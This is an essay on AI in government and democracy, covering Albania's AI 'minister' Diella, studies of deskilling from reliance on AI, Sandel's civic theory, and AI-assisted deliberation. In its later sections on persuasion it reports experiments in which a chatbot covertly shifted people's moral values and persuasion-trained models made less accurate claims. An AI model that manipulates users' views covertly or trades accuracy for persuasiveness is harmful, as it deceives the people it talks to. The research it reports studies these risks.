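In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented parliament with an AI-generated minister named Diella, an avatar in traditional costume that had begun as a virtual assistant on the government's website. According to Reporter.gr's Greek report *Ράμα*, Diella was to manage and award all public tenders and make them entirely free of corruption. The government gave no details of human oversight. The opposition called the appointment unconstitutional, and MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* noted that the government would not leave procurement to Diella alone.

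Choosing a firm to build a road is a better candidate for automation than most decisions in this section, because it rarely affects anyone's fundamental rights and a court can reopen it. A machine also can't be bribed, but the people who write its criteria, choose its data or run its servers can be. 24 Orë's *“Diella”, ministrja virtuale kundër korrupsionit, u krijua nga një agjenci nën hetim*, citing the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative journalists, reports that the agency that built Diella, Albania's virtual anti-corruption minister, is under investigation over rigged tenders. The investigation does not prove wrongdoing, but Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, already calls the minister a smokescreen for embezzlement.

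Diella's title of minister is harder to defend than its task. A minister has to answer to parliament, and Diella has no career or reputation to lose there. Australia automated the decisions but kept ministers who were nominally responsible for them. Albania did nearly the reverse, giving software the office that most needs a person while people went on handling the tenders.

Diella still has the title of minister. In November 2026 it presented a new system of centralised purchasing in a video, according to 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*. None of these reports names a contract it awarded by itself. In the Media and Information Agency's undated announcement *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, the economy minister still described bringing AI into procurement as a goal for the following autumn.

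Rama has also changed his account of how the system will work. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* reports Rama's announcement that a second system, Gjoni, will soon join Diella and handle a range of procurement processes. He said that, "contrary to what was said at the beginning", the process would not be closed off on Diella's screen, and anyone with concerns could check it by hand. Rama expects losing bidders to want to examine every page at first, and hopes they will come to accept that they deserved to lose.

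## Does relying on AI weaken people's own judgement?

When Rama promised that anyone with concerns could check Albania's tenders by hand, he assumed that some people would still know how. Appeals to a human judge and rules that let reviewers overrule a risk score depend on the same assumption. If relying on machines weakened people's judgement, these safeguards would fail even if the rules stayed in place.

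The hypothesis is that people learn judgement by exercising it, so they will lose it if they delegate it and won't acquire it if they never exercise it. The premise comes from Aristotle, who wrote that we become builders by building and just by doing just acts. The philosopher Shannon Vallor drew on it in 2013 and 2015 to argue that technology can cause moral deskilling. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) summarises accounts like hers as claiming that technology displaces chances to practise moral perception, practical wisdom and responsibility, for example when people defer to algorithms. If so, a parole board that had followed a risk score for ten years would be worse at seeing what a case called for, even after it stopped using the score.

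Practice does not always teach, however. Aristotle added that people become bad builders by building badly. Grove and colleagues found that clinicians' experience made little difference to how well they predicted, and a magistrate who never hears what happened to the people he released gets practice without correction. Vallor's argument therefore applies to practice that teaches something, and people lose little judgement by delegating decisions when practice taught them little.

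### Four things that look alike

*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, uses "deskilling" for the decline of a skill through disuse. Trainees who rely on AI from the start may never acquire the skill, and some medical researchers call this "never-skilling". People may also keep a skill but try less hard on a particular task. Or they may do less of one kind of work to do more of another, which can be sensible.

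*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) proposes measuring the harm by comparing how well people decide unaided after repeatedly using a tool with how well they would have decided had they never used it. Suppose a trainee radiologist gets 40% of hard cases right at the start. After a year with AI she gets 50% right unaided, but without AI she would have reached 70%. She has improved, but using AI has kept her from gaining another 20 points. An experienced colleague who falls from 80% to 70%, and would have stayed at 80% without AI, has lost skill he already had. To distinguish either effect from a temporary drop in effort, researchers need a comparison group and a test some time after the AI is removed, and few studies have both.

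### Doctors who stopped using AI

Colonoscopy offers some of the best evidence on whether experts lose skills when they rely on AI. A doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths called polyps, some of which can become cancer, and software can mark possible polyps on the screen. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of the software.

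The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations at the start and 27.2% at the end. For the seven less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9% and 36.3%, but that rise disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each examination. Six of the 13 doctors ended with a lower rate, five with a higher one, and two with about the same rate. The trial could have missed a small loss, because three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. It also had no group that never used the software, so ordinary improvement over the years could have hidden some harm.

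The study that people usually cite as evidence of deskilling is a 2025 retrospective by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues. It compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced Polish doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after their four centres introduced it. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, the doctors found adenomas, a type of polyp that can turn cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) sets out the published objections. The patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection, and the researchers did not report how long the doctors spent looking. The number of adenomas per examination and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

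The two studies may not conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI in their other examinations, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using the software. If so, the Polish doctors had probably become less watchful on the days without it, rather than forgetting how to find an adenoma. That would be bad for their patients, but it would not be the lasting loss the hypothesis predicts.

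Recruiters' work is closer to the kind of judgement at issue, because they assess people. In interviews for *Resume-ing Control* (2026), some showed signs of losing skill at evaluating applicants and of no longer deliberately choosing which tasks to give to AI. Some junior recruiters feared that they could not do parts of the job without it, while others had used it to learn new things. Nobody tested their skills, so the interviews are better evidence of what recruiters worry about than of whether they have lost skill.

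### Students and beginners

People who are still learning have more to lose, and controlled studies of them have produced conflicting results. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay on it. They allowed only some of the students to use AI. On a test straight afterwards, without AI, those students scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the rest, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead. Most of the students allowed to use AI asked the chatbot to explain things. The few who had it write for them handed in better essays on the day, but had no advantage when they wrote unaided a week later. Students chose how to use the chatbot, so this comparison is only suggestive.

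In 2025 Hamsa Bastani and colleagues reported an experiment in which nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey practised mathematics with or without a tutor built on GPT-4. *When AI performs, what remains?*, a 2026 review by Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, reports that students whose tutor answered any question got 48% higher grades in practice, but scored 17% lower in an exam without it than students who had never had a tutor. A version that gave hints instead of solutions removed most of that loss. In a randomised experiment by Judy Shen and Alex Tamkin, 52 software developers learned a new programming library with or without AI. Those with AI averaged about 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without it. According to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), AI did not save them a significant amount of time either.

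The results may differ because people were learning different things. Contractor and Reyes tested knowledge of a topic, which people can get from a good explanation. People learn to solve equations or use a programming library by attempting problems, and in the studies of those skills, AI made the attempts for them. If Aristotle is right that judgement comes from experience, it is more like solving problems than knowing about carbon capture, so the less encouraging results are more relevant.

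In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect outside experiments, using ten years of records from an online mathematics platform. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require moving a graph on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT appeared, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems. In a separate placement test, the same gap appeared when students worked unsupervised but not when they were supervised.

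On supervised questions testing what students had retained, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25%, again relative to graph problems. A student with a 60% chance of answering correctly would drop to about 53%. The 25% estimate is uncertain, with a range from 2% to 44%, and the researchers could not see who had used AI. But it is hard to think of another change that would affect only word problems and only since ChatGPT's release.

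Four professors at the University of Minnesota gave one of two groups of law students AI to help them draw together legal sources. La Gaceta's *La IA puede acelerar el trabajo jurídico* puts the number of students at 91. Both groups then applied the law to a client's problem without AI. The professors write in the National Law Review's *Does AI Make Lawyers Worse at Thinking?* that they had expected the AI group to do worse, but it did better. They think AI gave those students better groundwork, so the result may be due more to good notes than to stronger reasoning. When both groups then used AI to revise their memos, weak memos improved and strong ones often got worse.

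In the other experiment, a three-month study funded by Google, the economist David Autor and six Google researchers gave some of 133 American patent lawyers an AI drafting assistant. Market Business News' *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* reports that the assistant improved their drafts throughout. Later the lawyers reviewed a patent application without it. Among those who had used the assistant, lawyers with at least seven years' experience did better than colleagues who had never had it. Junior lawyers showed no gain on average, but they had not become worse lawyers.

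### Trying less, or working on something else

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 American adults. In the second, some participants solved eleven fraction problems with a chatbot that already had the answers. The researchers then removed it without warning and set three more problems. Participants who had used the chatbot solved 71% of these, compared with 77% for those who had worked alone. Those who said they had mainly asked it for answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. The gap was wider in a reading test, where participants who had used AI answered 76% of questions correctly, compared with 89% for those who had not, and skipped more questions.

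The participants in Liu and colleagues' experiment would not have forgotten fractions in fifteen minutes. Those who worked alone had just had more practice, and those who had grown used to instant answers may have found the effort less worthwhile, especially since their pay did not depend on being right. Everyone was tested immediately, so the experiment does not show whether the effect lasted until the next day. Another randomised experiment, *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), found no harm once participants lost access to AI, and a modest benefit for the less educated.

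In a much-publicised 2025 study, Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues asked 54 people to write essays with a chatbot, with a search engine or with neither, and recorded their brains' electrical activity. *Brainrot* (2026) reports that over four months the chatbot users did worse on neural, linguistic and behavioural measures. Weaker brain activity while a machine composes the sentences shows that the writer is doing less at that moment, as one would expect. It is poor evidence of lasting harm, particularly as only 18 people returned for the final session, in which they switched tools.

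People who put less effort into one task because of AI may put more into another. When Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 knowledge workers in 2025, those with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking, and those with more confidence in themselves reported more. *Critical Thinking with Generative AI* (2026) stresses another of the survey's findings, that the workers' thinking had moved from producing material to verifying it, combining it and overseeing the task. This could be a sensible division of labour, but the survey relied on self-reports, and people are often poor at checking, as the doctors who accepted planted errors showed. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) draws on Vallor to suggest that people who lose technical skills might gain humane ones, if they deliberately attend to their own character and judgement.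 It also warns that people will forget how to do whichever narrow task they always delegate first.

### Has anyone measured moral judgement?

None of these studies tested moral or political judgement. Researchers counted polyps, marks and solved fractions because those have right answers. The scoping review found that work on moral deskilling is mostly conceptual, with few exceptions, including one quasi-experimental classroom study.

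Experiments have shown that AI can change moral opinions. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people rated moral scenarios and then discussed some of them with a chatbot instructed to shift their views. Their ratings moved in the intended direction, towards strictness or leniency, and had moved further two weeks later. The participants did not realise that the chatbot was meant to persuade them. This is a reason to worry about manipulation, but people whose opinions have changed may still reason about new cases as well as before.

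Delegation can also make it easier to behave badly. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) describes experiments by Nils Köbis and colleagues in which people asked a machine to be more dishonest when they could give it a general goal than when they had to specify each action. The experiments don't show whether people are less honest afterwards. The paper's own model suggests that AI agents acting for people could also change how common each moral preference is, by changing which preferences are advantageous, even if no individual's preferences change.

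Researchers could test Vallor's claim directly by giving parole officers unfamiliar cases without a score, asking which facts matter and why, and repeating the exercise after a year in which only some of the officers had used the score. They would need people to rate the answers. The raters would disagree about some, but they could still notice if an officer overlooked that a prisoner was nearly blind.

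Until someone runs such a test, the case for moral deskilling rests on an imperfect analogy with technical skill. Radiologists read scans only at work, but everyone makes moral judgements outside work too, so an official who stopped deciding parole cases would still get plenty of moral practice. Vallor's defenders could reply that raising children does not teach anyone to weigh a stranger's liberty against the public's safety. The hypothesis is therefore most plausible for professionals whose work includes judgements they make nowhere else. It would become plausible for everyone if people began routinely taking their private dilemmas to a chatbot.

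### Handing skills to tools

For centuries, people have let tools replace their skills without obvious harm. Few of us can grind grain, navigate by the stars or use logarithm tables, and hardly anyone minds. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* concludes that the evidence that AI erodes people's skills is still slight compared with the reassuring record of earlier technologies.

That record is a good guide when the tool is reliable and people can check it without the skill it replaces. A shopkeeper who can't do long division can still use a rough estimate to see that a calculator's answer is absurd. But to tell whether a recommendation is sound, a parole board member has to weigh the same considerations as if she were deciding by herself. Liu and colleagues add that some skills are steps to others. Someone who never masters fractions will struggle with algebra, even if no employer ever asks for fractions.

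Reliability can be put in numbers. Let a be the share of cases in which the tool is available, G the errors it saves in each of those cases, and L the extra errors that people make in the remaining cases because they are out of practice. Relying on the tool reduces errors overall when:

a × G > (1 − a) × L

If the tool prevents 5 errors in every 100 cases when it is available, and lack of practice causes 20 more in every 100 when it is missing, the tool has to be available more than 80% of the time to reduce errors overall. A calculator easily meets that condition. But the formula leaves out cases in which the tool is working and gives a wrong answer that nobody has the skill to notice. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) points out that more reliable systems erode the abilities people need when those systems fail.

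### If the machine never made a mistake

Yao (2026) argues in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* that some people would still need to keep these skills even if AI were flawless. Yao imagines an AI that carries out every task perfectly once somebody has set the goal, but has no authority to decide which goals are right, whose interests count or who must answer for the result. A public agency might use such an AI to send an applicant a clear and correct refusal. If she cannot reach anyone who can explain why the rule is the way it is, she has no way to question it.

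Yao separates three claims that people often confuse: that AI makes a task unnecessary, that it makes a skill less worth teaching, and that it makes the practice that forms a person's judgement obsolete. The first two can be true without the third. A machine can now produce an essay, but writing one teaches a person what counts as evidence and when to resist a conclusion. People need such abilities to set goals, give reasons, challenge decisions, refuse or redesign a system, and take part in shared practices. Yao calls it "capacity dissolution" when decisions are still made but people can no longer explain, contest or repair them. This can happen even while specialists keep their skills and people keep a formal right of appeal.

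The argument is conceptual and rests on no measurements. It also assumes part of its conclusion, since if AI may not choose goals, people must do so by definition. AI can also help with some of the abilities on Yao's list. A language model can explain the refusal to the applicant, find the weak point in the agency's reasoning and draft her appeal, which many people could not do for themselves before. She would still have to decide whether the rule was unfair or merely unwelcome, and whether she believed the model's objection.

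Yao does not expect everybody to master everything. Citizens already delegate lawmaking to representatives, and this is compatible with democracy as long as enough citizens can criticise and replace them. How many is enough, and which abilities they need, depends on what citizens are expected to do in a democracy. Yao suggests that institutions deliberately keep some effort in place, for example by having people explain a choice before they delegate it. Riva and colleagues describe an experiment with 199 American adults in which deliberate obstacles of this kind reduced over-reliance on AI advice, though people liked them less. The experiment covered a single task and did not test whether anybody kept a skill. A parole board could require its members to write down their own view of a prisoner before seeing the score, but that would use up much of the time the score was supposed to save.

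## What judgement does democracy need from its citizens?

Yao thinks a democracy can delegate a great deal, as long as enough citizens are able to criticise and replace the people who decide for them. Sandel asks for more, because he believes people are free only if they share in deciding how they live together. In his view, citizens who only check other people's decisions have lost some freedom, even when the decisions are good. He developed most of this theory, a demanding version of the civic argument, long before language models existed.

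### Two ideas of freedom

Sandel describes a consumerist idea of freedom, in which people are free when they can satisfy their preferences without stopping others from satisfying theirs. The civic idea is that people are free when they have a meaningful say in the forces that govern their collective life. In *Democracy's Discontent*, Sandel (1996) calls the civic idea "republican", after an old tradition of thought about self-governing republics, not the American party.

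Suppose a town lets software set its budget, and the software predicts residents' preferences so well that the bus routes, library hours and taxes suit them better than the council's ever did. On the consumerist idea, the residents are better off and have lost nothing. On the civic idea, they are less free because they no longer decide these matters together. They have also lost chances to learn what their neighbours need and to change their minds about what they want. The software takes their wants as given, whereas people who judge as Arendt described, by imagining how a question looks from other positions, may come to want something else.

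Sandel developed this view against the liberalism of John Rawls, the American philosopher who wrote *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls asked what social arrangements people would choose if they did not know what place in society they would occupy. *The pessimist who became a prophet* (Sandbu, 2026) recounts Sandel's reply that people stripped of their ties to family, faith and country could not reach the conclusions Rawls drew. Sandel also objects to what this liberalism does to politics. Under it, the state should give citizens a framework of rights, stay neutral between their moral and religious views, and let them choose their own ends. *Democracy's Discontent* calls a society run this way a "procedural republic".

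Citizens have to learn to govern themselves, so Sandel wants a "formative politics" that cultivates the qualities of character they need. The quality he mentions most often in recent interviews is listening. He told TIME (2025) that this means listening for the moral convictions behind people's opinions, especially when we disagree with them. He saw it done well in 1971, when as a schoolboy he debated Ronald Reagan, then governor of California. According to the Harvard Gazette, Reagan disarmed the students without persuading them, partly by taking them seriously.

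### Markets, then experts

In a passage from *What Money Can't Buy* (2012) published by HuffPost, Sandel argues that when people avoid a moral question, markets decide it for them. *What Isn't for Sale?* (Sandel, 2012) gives the example of a kidney. If one adult wants to sell a kidney and another wants to buy it, the economist's only question is the price. A country that can't agree whether such sales are degrading might try to avoid the argument by letting people trade as they please, but that would give one side the outcome it wanted.

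Markets also tend to settle how much we value each other's work. In Sandel and Acemoglu (2026), *Reclaiming Democracy From the Market*, Sandel mentions Walter White, the television character who earns little as a chemistry teacher and millions as a drug dealer. Nobody thinks White contributed more to society as a dealer, so we can evidently judge the worth of work without looking at the pay. Sugden (2022), in *Markets, merit and the dignity of labour*, questions Sandel's claim that meritocracy is a market value. Friedrich Hayek had argued earlier that pay in a market reflects what buyers will give for a service, not what the seller deserves. On that view, people are mistaken when they treat a salary as a measure of what someone deserves. Sandel could agree, and add that people will go on making this mistake if they never discuss what work is worth.

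Experts can take over moral questions in the same way. Sandel told Sandbu that when citizens have to leave their convictions outside public debate, markets and technocrats end up deciding the fundamental questions. In Sandel's view, for example, Barack Obama treated the 2008 financial crisis as a technical problem for specialists when it was also a question about the role of finance in a democracy.

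During the pandemic, officials who had to decide whether to close schools often said they were just following the science. In Harvard Magazine's *Making Waves with Philosophy*, Sandel calls this a way of evading responsibility for political judgements. An epidemiologist can estimate how many infections a closure would prevent, but not how many weeks of lost schooling that is worth, just as a parole board's risk score doesn't measure how bad a needless detention is. The complaint is fairer to officials who kept schools closed for months than to those who had to act within days. Sandel doesn't reject expertise, but he says in Prospect's *Michael Sandel* that people mistrust experts because some seemingly technical decisions are "smuggling in values" without public debate.

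Sandel thinks a public debate with no moral content is dangerous. Citizens can't put up with it for long, he argues, so religious fundamentalism or extreme nationalism eventually takes its place. In 1996 he predicted a politics that would harden borders and promise to "take back our country", and many people now consider this prophetic.

But one successful prediction doesn't establish the cause. Decades of flat wages for ordinary workers, which Sandel himself stresses, might have produced much the same anger even if public debate had been full of moral argument. Sandbu also suggested to Sandel that Scandinavian countries had combined open markets with social cohesion, and that he might be relying too heavily on the American case. Sandel replied by pointing to Europe's populist movements. They support his explanation only if Europe's public debate had been as empty of moral argument as America's,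 which he does not show.

### Algorithms as a substitute for moral argument

Sandel has said that AI makes human bias look objective and that the hardest question it raises is the role of judgement, but he has not gone as far as calling algorithms the successor to markets and experts. He told Acemoglu that citizens should debate what counts as a valuable contribution to the economy instead of leaving it to markets, and should take back from Silicon Valley investors the power to decide what technology is for. He also agreed with Sandbu's suggestion that effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good, appeals to people for the same reason as markets, because both turn moral questions into calculations.

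It is reasonable to infer that markets and experts attract politicians because their answers look neutral, which lets politicians avoid an argument, and that algorithms can do the same. In England in 2020, Ofqual used a model to carry out the education secretary's choice to keep results similar to earlier years, and most of the public argument began only after students had seen their grades.

Handing judgement to algorithms is worse in some respects than handing it to markets or experts, and better in others. A shopper can refuse to pay and a minister can question an adviser, but Calvin Alexander could do nothing about his risk score. However, somebody has to specify what an algorithm predicts and where its cut-off lies, which gives citizens something more definite to debate than the unwritten values behind a market price.

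Louisiana's parole law also fits the pattern badly. Legislators chose the cut-off in a public statute, and being tough on crime is a moral position, so nobody was avoiding moral argument. But Louisiana did give up the parole board's judgement in particular cases. Sandel's theory therefore supports public debate about targets and thresholds more directly than it supports having a person decide every case.

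To defend judgement in particular cases, Sandel would need another of his ideas, which he takes from Alexis de Tocqueville, the nineteenth-century French writer on American democracy. In Sandel and Gardels (2026), *The Vulnerability Of The Liberal Neutral State*, he explains Tocqueville's view that citizens learn to govern first in the small sphere within their reach, and then in larger ones. Jurors and members of a local school board learn this way, but when a welfare official decides a claim in private, only the official gets the practice. Tocqueville's idea is therefore a good reason not to replace juries with software, but a much weaker reason to keep software out of a welfare office.

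### Should the state form character?

Many liberals fear formative politics because a state that cultivates virtue has to decide what virtue is. Sandel accepts that formative politics is risky but thinks trying to avoid it is riskier, according to *Public Philosophy*, Commonweal's review of his essays.

Acemoglu, who agrees with much of Sandel's argument, said in their conversation that some religious communities pressure young members not to leave, and that communities with strong traditions can be hostile to gay people or atheists. He thinks different communities can flourish side by side only if the law protects a core of individual freedoms from all of them. Sandel answered that individual rights are indispensable, but that we cannot justify them without some idea of a good life. He would protect free speech, for example, because citizens need it to govern themselves.

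This defence protects political speech well, but it gives weaker protection to freedoms that contribute little to self-government, such as the freedom to leave a religious community quietly or to live with the person one loves. Sandel could argue that these freedoms are part of a good life, but then their protection would depend on his winning that argument.

Sandel's preferred example is same-sex marriage. He says American law changed because the public changed its mind, as people discovered that some of their friends, neighbours and children were gay or lesbian, and talked about it in families and congregations. He contrasts this with *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 abortion ruling in which the Supreme Court claimed to be neutral about the moral status of the fetus but laid down rules that seemed to take a side. The New York Review of Books places Sandel in a wider debate about whether progressives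 should defend individual rights against majority opinion or concentrate on changing that opinion.

The Court overturned *Roe* in 2022, which supports Sandel's suspicion that rights are fragile when the public has not been persuaded. A liberal would point to the 49 years before that, when American women had a right that many state legislatures would have denied them, and would ask why a gay couple in 1990 should have had to wait for their rights until their neighbours changed their minds.

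Others doubt that moral argument can settle such questions. The sociologist Daniel Bell told Sandel in the 1980s that no society could survive if it brought into politics the moral and cultural matters on which people will not compromise. The British philosopher John Gray would let different places live by different rules. Sandel has some sympathy with Gray, though he thinks a country has to decide some questions as a whole. He tells Bell's followers that nobody can know which disagreements are beyond compromise until people have tried to persuade each other.

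Nathan Gardels, the editor interviewing Sandel, raised the awkward point that Donald Trump's movement has arguably given politics the moral meaning Sandel wanted it to have in the 1980s. Sandel agreed that the movement speaks powerfully about community and belonging, and blamed liberals for abandoning those subjects to the right. His answer shows how much he is prepared to risk, because inviting everyone's convictions into politics does not determine whose will prevail.

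### Is it enough to vote governments out?

Some defenders of democracy think Sandel asks too much of citizens. The philosopher Karl Popper valued democracy mainly because it lets people get rid of bad rulers without bloodshed. In 1942, the economist Joseph Schumpeter described it as a competition between leaders for votes. He thought most people reason badly about politics because a single vote has so little effect that they have no incentive to think hard. On this view, citizens need only judge whether the government has done well enough to stay in office.

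The political scientist William Riker made a mathematical argument for this position in 1982. Imagine three equal groups of voters choosing between three parole policies: a strict cut-off based on a risk score, a score that only advises the board, and no score.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Strict cut-off | Advisory score | No score |
| Group B | Advisory score | No score | Strict cut-off |
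| Group C | No score | Strict cut-off | Advisory score |

Two of the three groups prefer the cut-off to the advisory score, two prefer the advisory score to no score, and two prefer no score to the cut-off. Whichever policy wins, a majority prefers another, and an official who controls the order of the votes can control the result. Riker concluded that elections let voters remove officials but cannot reveal a will of the people.

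Discussion can make this problem less likely, even if it doesn't produce agreement. The cycle cannot arise if every voter places the policies in the same order along a line, say from strict to lenient, and prefers policies closer to their own position. Group C breaks this pattern by liking both extremes better than the middle. In 2013 Christian List and colleagues studied deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens discusses an issue before giving its opinions, and found that discussion tended to bring people's preferences closer to this pattern. So Sandel can accept Riker's mathematics and still say that voters who have reasoned together have a better claim to a common will than those who have not.

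Popper and Schumpeter's kind of democracy also requires some judgement. Voters can't punish a government for an automated scheme unless they know what the scheme does and can tell that it is wrong. Australians voted out the government that created Robodebt only after the scheme had ended. But this view gives no reason to object to a decision just because a machine made it, provided that voters can find out about the decision and dismiss the government that uses the machine.

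Sandel's main practical proposal, citizens' assemblies chosen by lot, would also answer the charge that ordinary people aren't up to the task. If these assemblies work, he suggests, a country could have one elected house of parliament and one chosen by lottery. He says about 62% of Americans have no four-year degree, but only one senator and about 5% of House members lack one. A lottery would bring in people who are seldom elected. It would also partly address Acemoglu's worry that, in practice, judgements about value are made by an educated elite, who subsidise opera but not heavy metal.

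In the best-known example, an Irish citizens' assembly recommended relaxing the constitutional ban on abortion, and voters approved the change in a 2018 referendum. Bell thought societies should keep this kind of question out of politics. But such assemblies include only a hundred or two hundred people and can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, so nearly all citizens still take no part.

### A machine that drafts common ground

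AI might let far more people take part in democratic deliberation. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, a system named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who based legitimacy on free and equal discussion. Each member of a small group in Britain wrote a private opinion on a political question. One language model drafted many possible group statements from these opinions. Another predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule selected a winner from the predicted rankings. The members then criticised the winning statement, and the system revised it.

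More than 5,700 people took part in the experiments. In one comparison, group members preferred the machine's statements to those written by a randomly chosen participant 56% of the time. That is a modest lead over an amateur, and the comparison does not show how the machine would do against a trained mediator. Independent judges also rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative and fairer. Group members' views moved closer together after the process, and the revised statements took account of dissenters' criticisms rather than simply repeating the majority's opinion. A later trial with a representative sample of the British public had similar results.

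The members wrote to the machine, which replied to them all, and they did not talk to one another. The machine did not check facts or keep people to the subject. This is efficient if the goal is an acceptable statement. For Sandel it leaves out the most important part, because the members relied on the machine to find out what the others cared about instead of listening to one another.

Sandel wants citizens to argue about their moral differences, with no guarantee that they will agree. He calls this a "pluralism of engagement" and contrasts it with a "toleration of avoidance", which keeps the peace by leaving those differences alone. A statement that opponents can all sign may express something they share, or it may be worded so that each can read it their own way. The judges' ratings suggest that the machine's statements weren't merely vague, but they don't show that the members had confronted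 what divided them.

### Accepting defeat

People also have to accept decisions they voted against, which political scientists call losers' consent. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built to encourage it. An AI interviewer talked to people for about 45 minutes about their lives and their views on work. A language model then predicted how much each person would support a proposal, such as a $30 minimum wage. Voters could see everyone's predicted position on a chart and listen to recordings of people explaining what had shaped their views.

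In an experiment, 181 Americans each took the interview, saw the chart, did both or did neither. Everyone voted on three proposals and then learned that the decision had gone against them. Those who saw the chart trusted the outcome more, by about 0.7 standard deviations, and felt they understood it better. They also thought other participants were more rational and more worthy of respect. They were only slightly more willing to abide by the decision, and their views on the policies hardly changed.

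The chart raised trust much less among people who had also been interviewed, by roughly 0.2 of a standard deviation. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people had put more of themselves into the process and minded losing more. If so, people who take a larger part in a decision may find defeat harder to accept, which would trouble anyone who hopes that participation will calm politics. The sample was small, and the comparison group received only a bare announcement, so showing people other voters' reasons without using AI might have worked as well.

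The participants' trust was also misplaced, because the researchers had fixed the results. They chose which people appeared on each chart so that its average matched the decision they planned to announce. This was a reasonable way to study people on the losing side of a decision. But it shows that an institution could use sincere recordings of real people to win acceptance for a majority that did not exist, much as a nominal reviewer can make an automated verdict seem fair.

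### Being persuaded by a machine

Sandel hopes that citizens will try to persuade each other and sometimes find themselves persuaded. Machines are now good at persuading people. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), nearly 77,000 British adults each talked to one of 19 language models, which tried to change their minds on one of 707 political issues. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more so. Tailoring the arguments to the individual made much less difference.

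The most effective approach was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence. That is encouraging in one way, since it suggests that people respond more to apparent reasons than to psychological tricks. But a check of more than 466,000 of the models' claims found that the methods that made models more persuasive generally made them less accurate. Voters persuaded by the evidence were therefore sometimes relying on false claims.

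AI can persuade people with accurate claims. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had more than 2,000 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with a chatbot that argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. A professional fact-checker who examined 128 of the chatbot's claims rated all but one true. The task may partly explain this accuracy, because it is easier to stay accurate when arguing against a falsehood than when arguing for an assigned side of a political question.

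Even a completely accurate chatbot would not be the kind of partner Sandel describes if its developer had told it which side to take. It would make the same case to the next voter no matter how good this voter's reply was. A human campaigner may also refuse to change her case, but she has to live under the policy she argues for and can visit only a limited number of homes in an evening.

### Who chooses the questions?

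In all these experiments, the participants answered questions that somebody else had chosen. John Palfrey, president of the MacArthur Foundation, thinks people are irreplaceable in choosing the questions. In late 2026, he wrote in *If AI thinks for us, democracy will suffer* that AI excels at recognising patterns but cannot decide which questions are worth asking or what kind of future we should try to build.

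It is already doubtful that AI models are unable to ask worthwhile questions. In Kanke's study, which had no human participants for comparison, AI auditors judged nearly half of the models' proposed experiments sound, valuable and new. A model given thousands of complaints about Australian welfare debts might well have suggested asking whether income averaging was lawful.

Palfrey thinks otherwise because questions about justice or surveillance have no single solution for pattern recognition to find. But people can't find a single solution to them either. If several answers are reasonable, one becomes a society's answer because its members adopt it. A travel app could suggest a holiday that a group of friends would all enjoy, but it isn't their plan until they agree to go. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that governing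 by data has no established science for choosing what goal to optimise for.

Choosing the question is also a form of power. The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in 1962 that powerful people often get their way by keeping an issue from coming up. If a model set the agenda for a citizens' assembly, whoever trained or instructed the model could keep issues off it, perhaps without the members noticing. This is a better argument than Palfrey's, because it would still hold if AI became very good at spotting important questions. It doesn't rule out a model that suggests topics, provided that the members can add their own and reject the model's.

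### Help or replacement

Whether AI supports civic freedom depends on which parts of a citizen's work it takes over. Pournaras and colleagues describe a chapter by Serge Sharoff, who argues that public deliberation favours people who already know the right vocabulary and style of argument. AI could rewrite official documents in plain language for everyone else and help them turn their experience into arguments that others will recognise. Someone who uses it this way takes part in a debate that would otherwise have excluded her, and still has to decide what she thinks.

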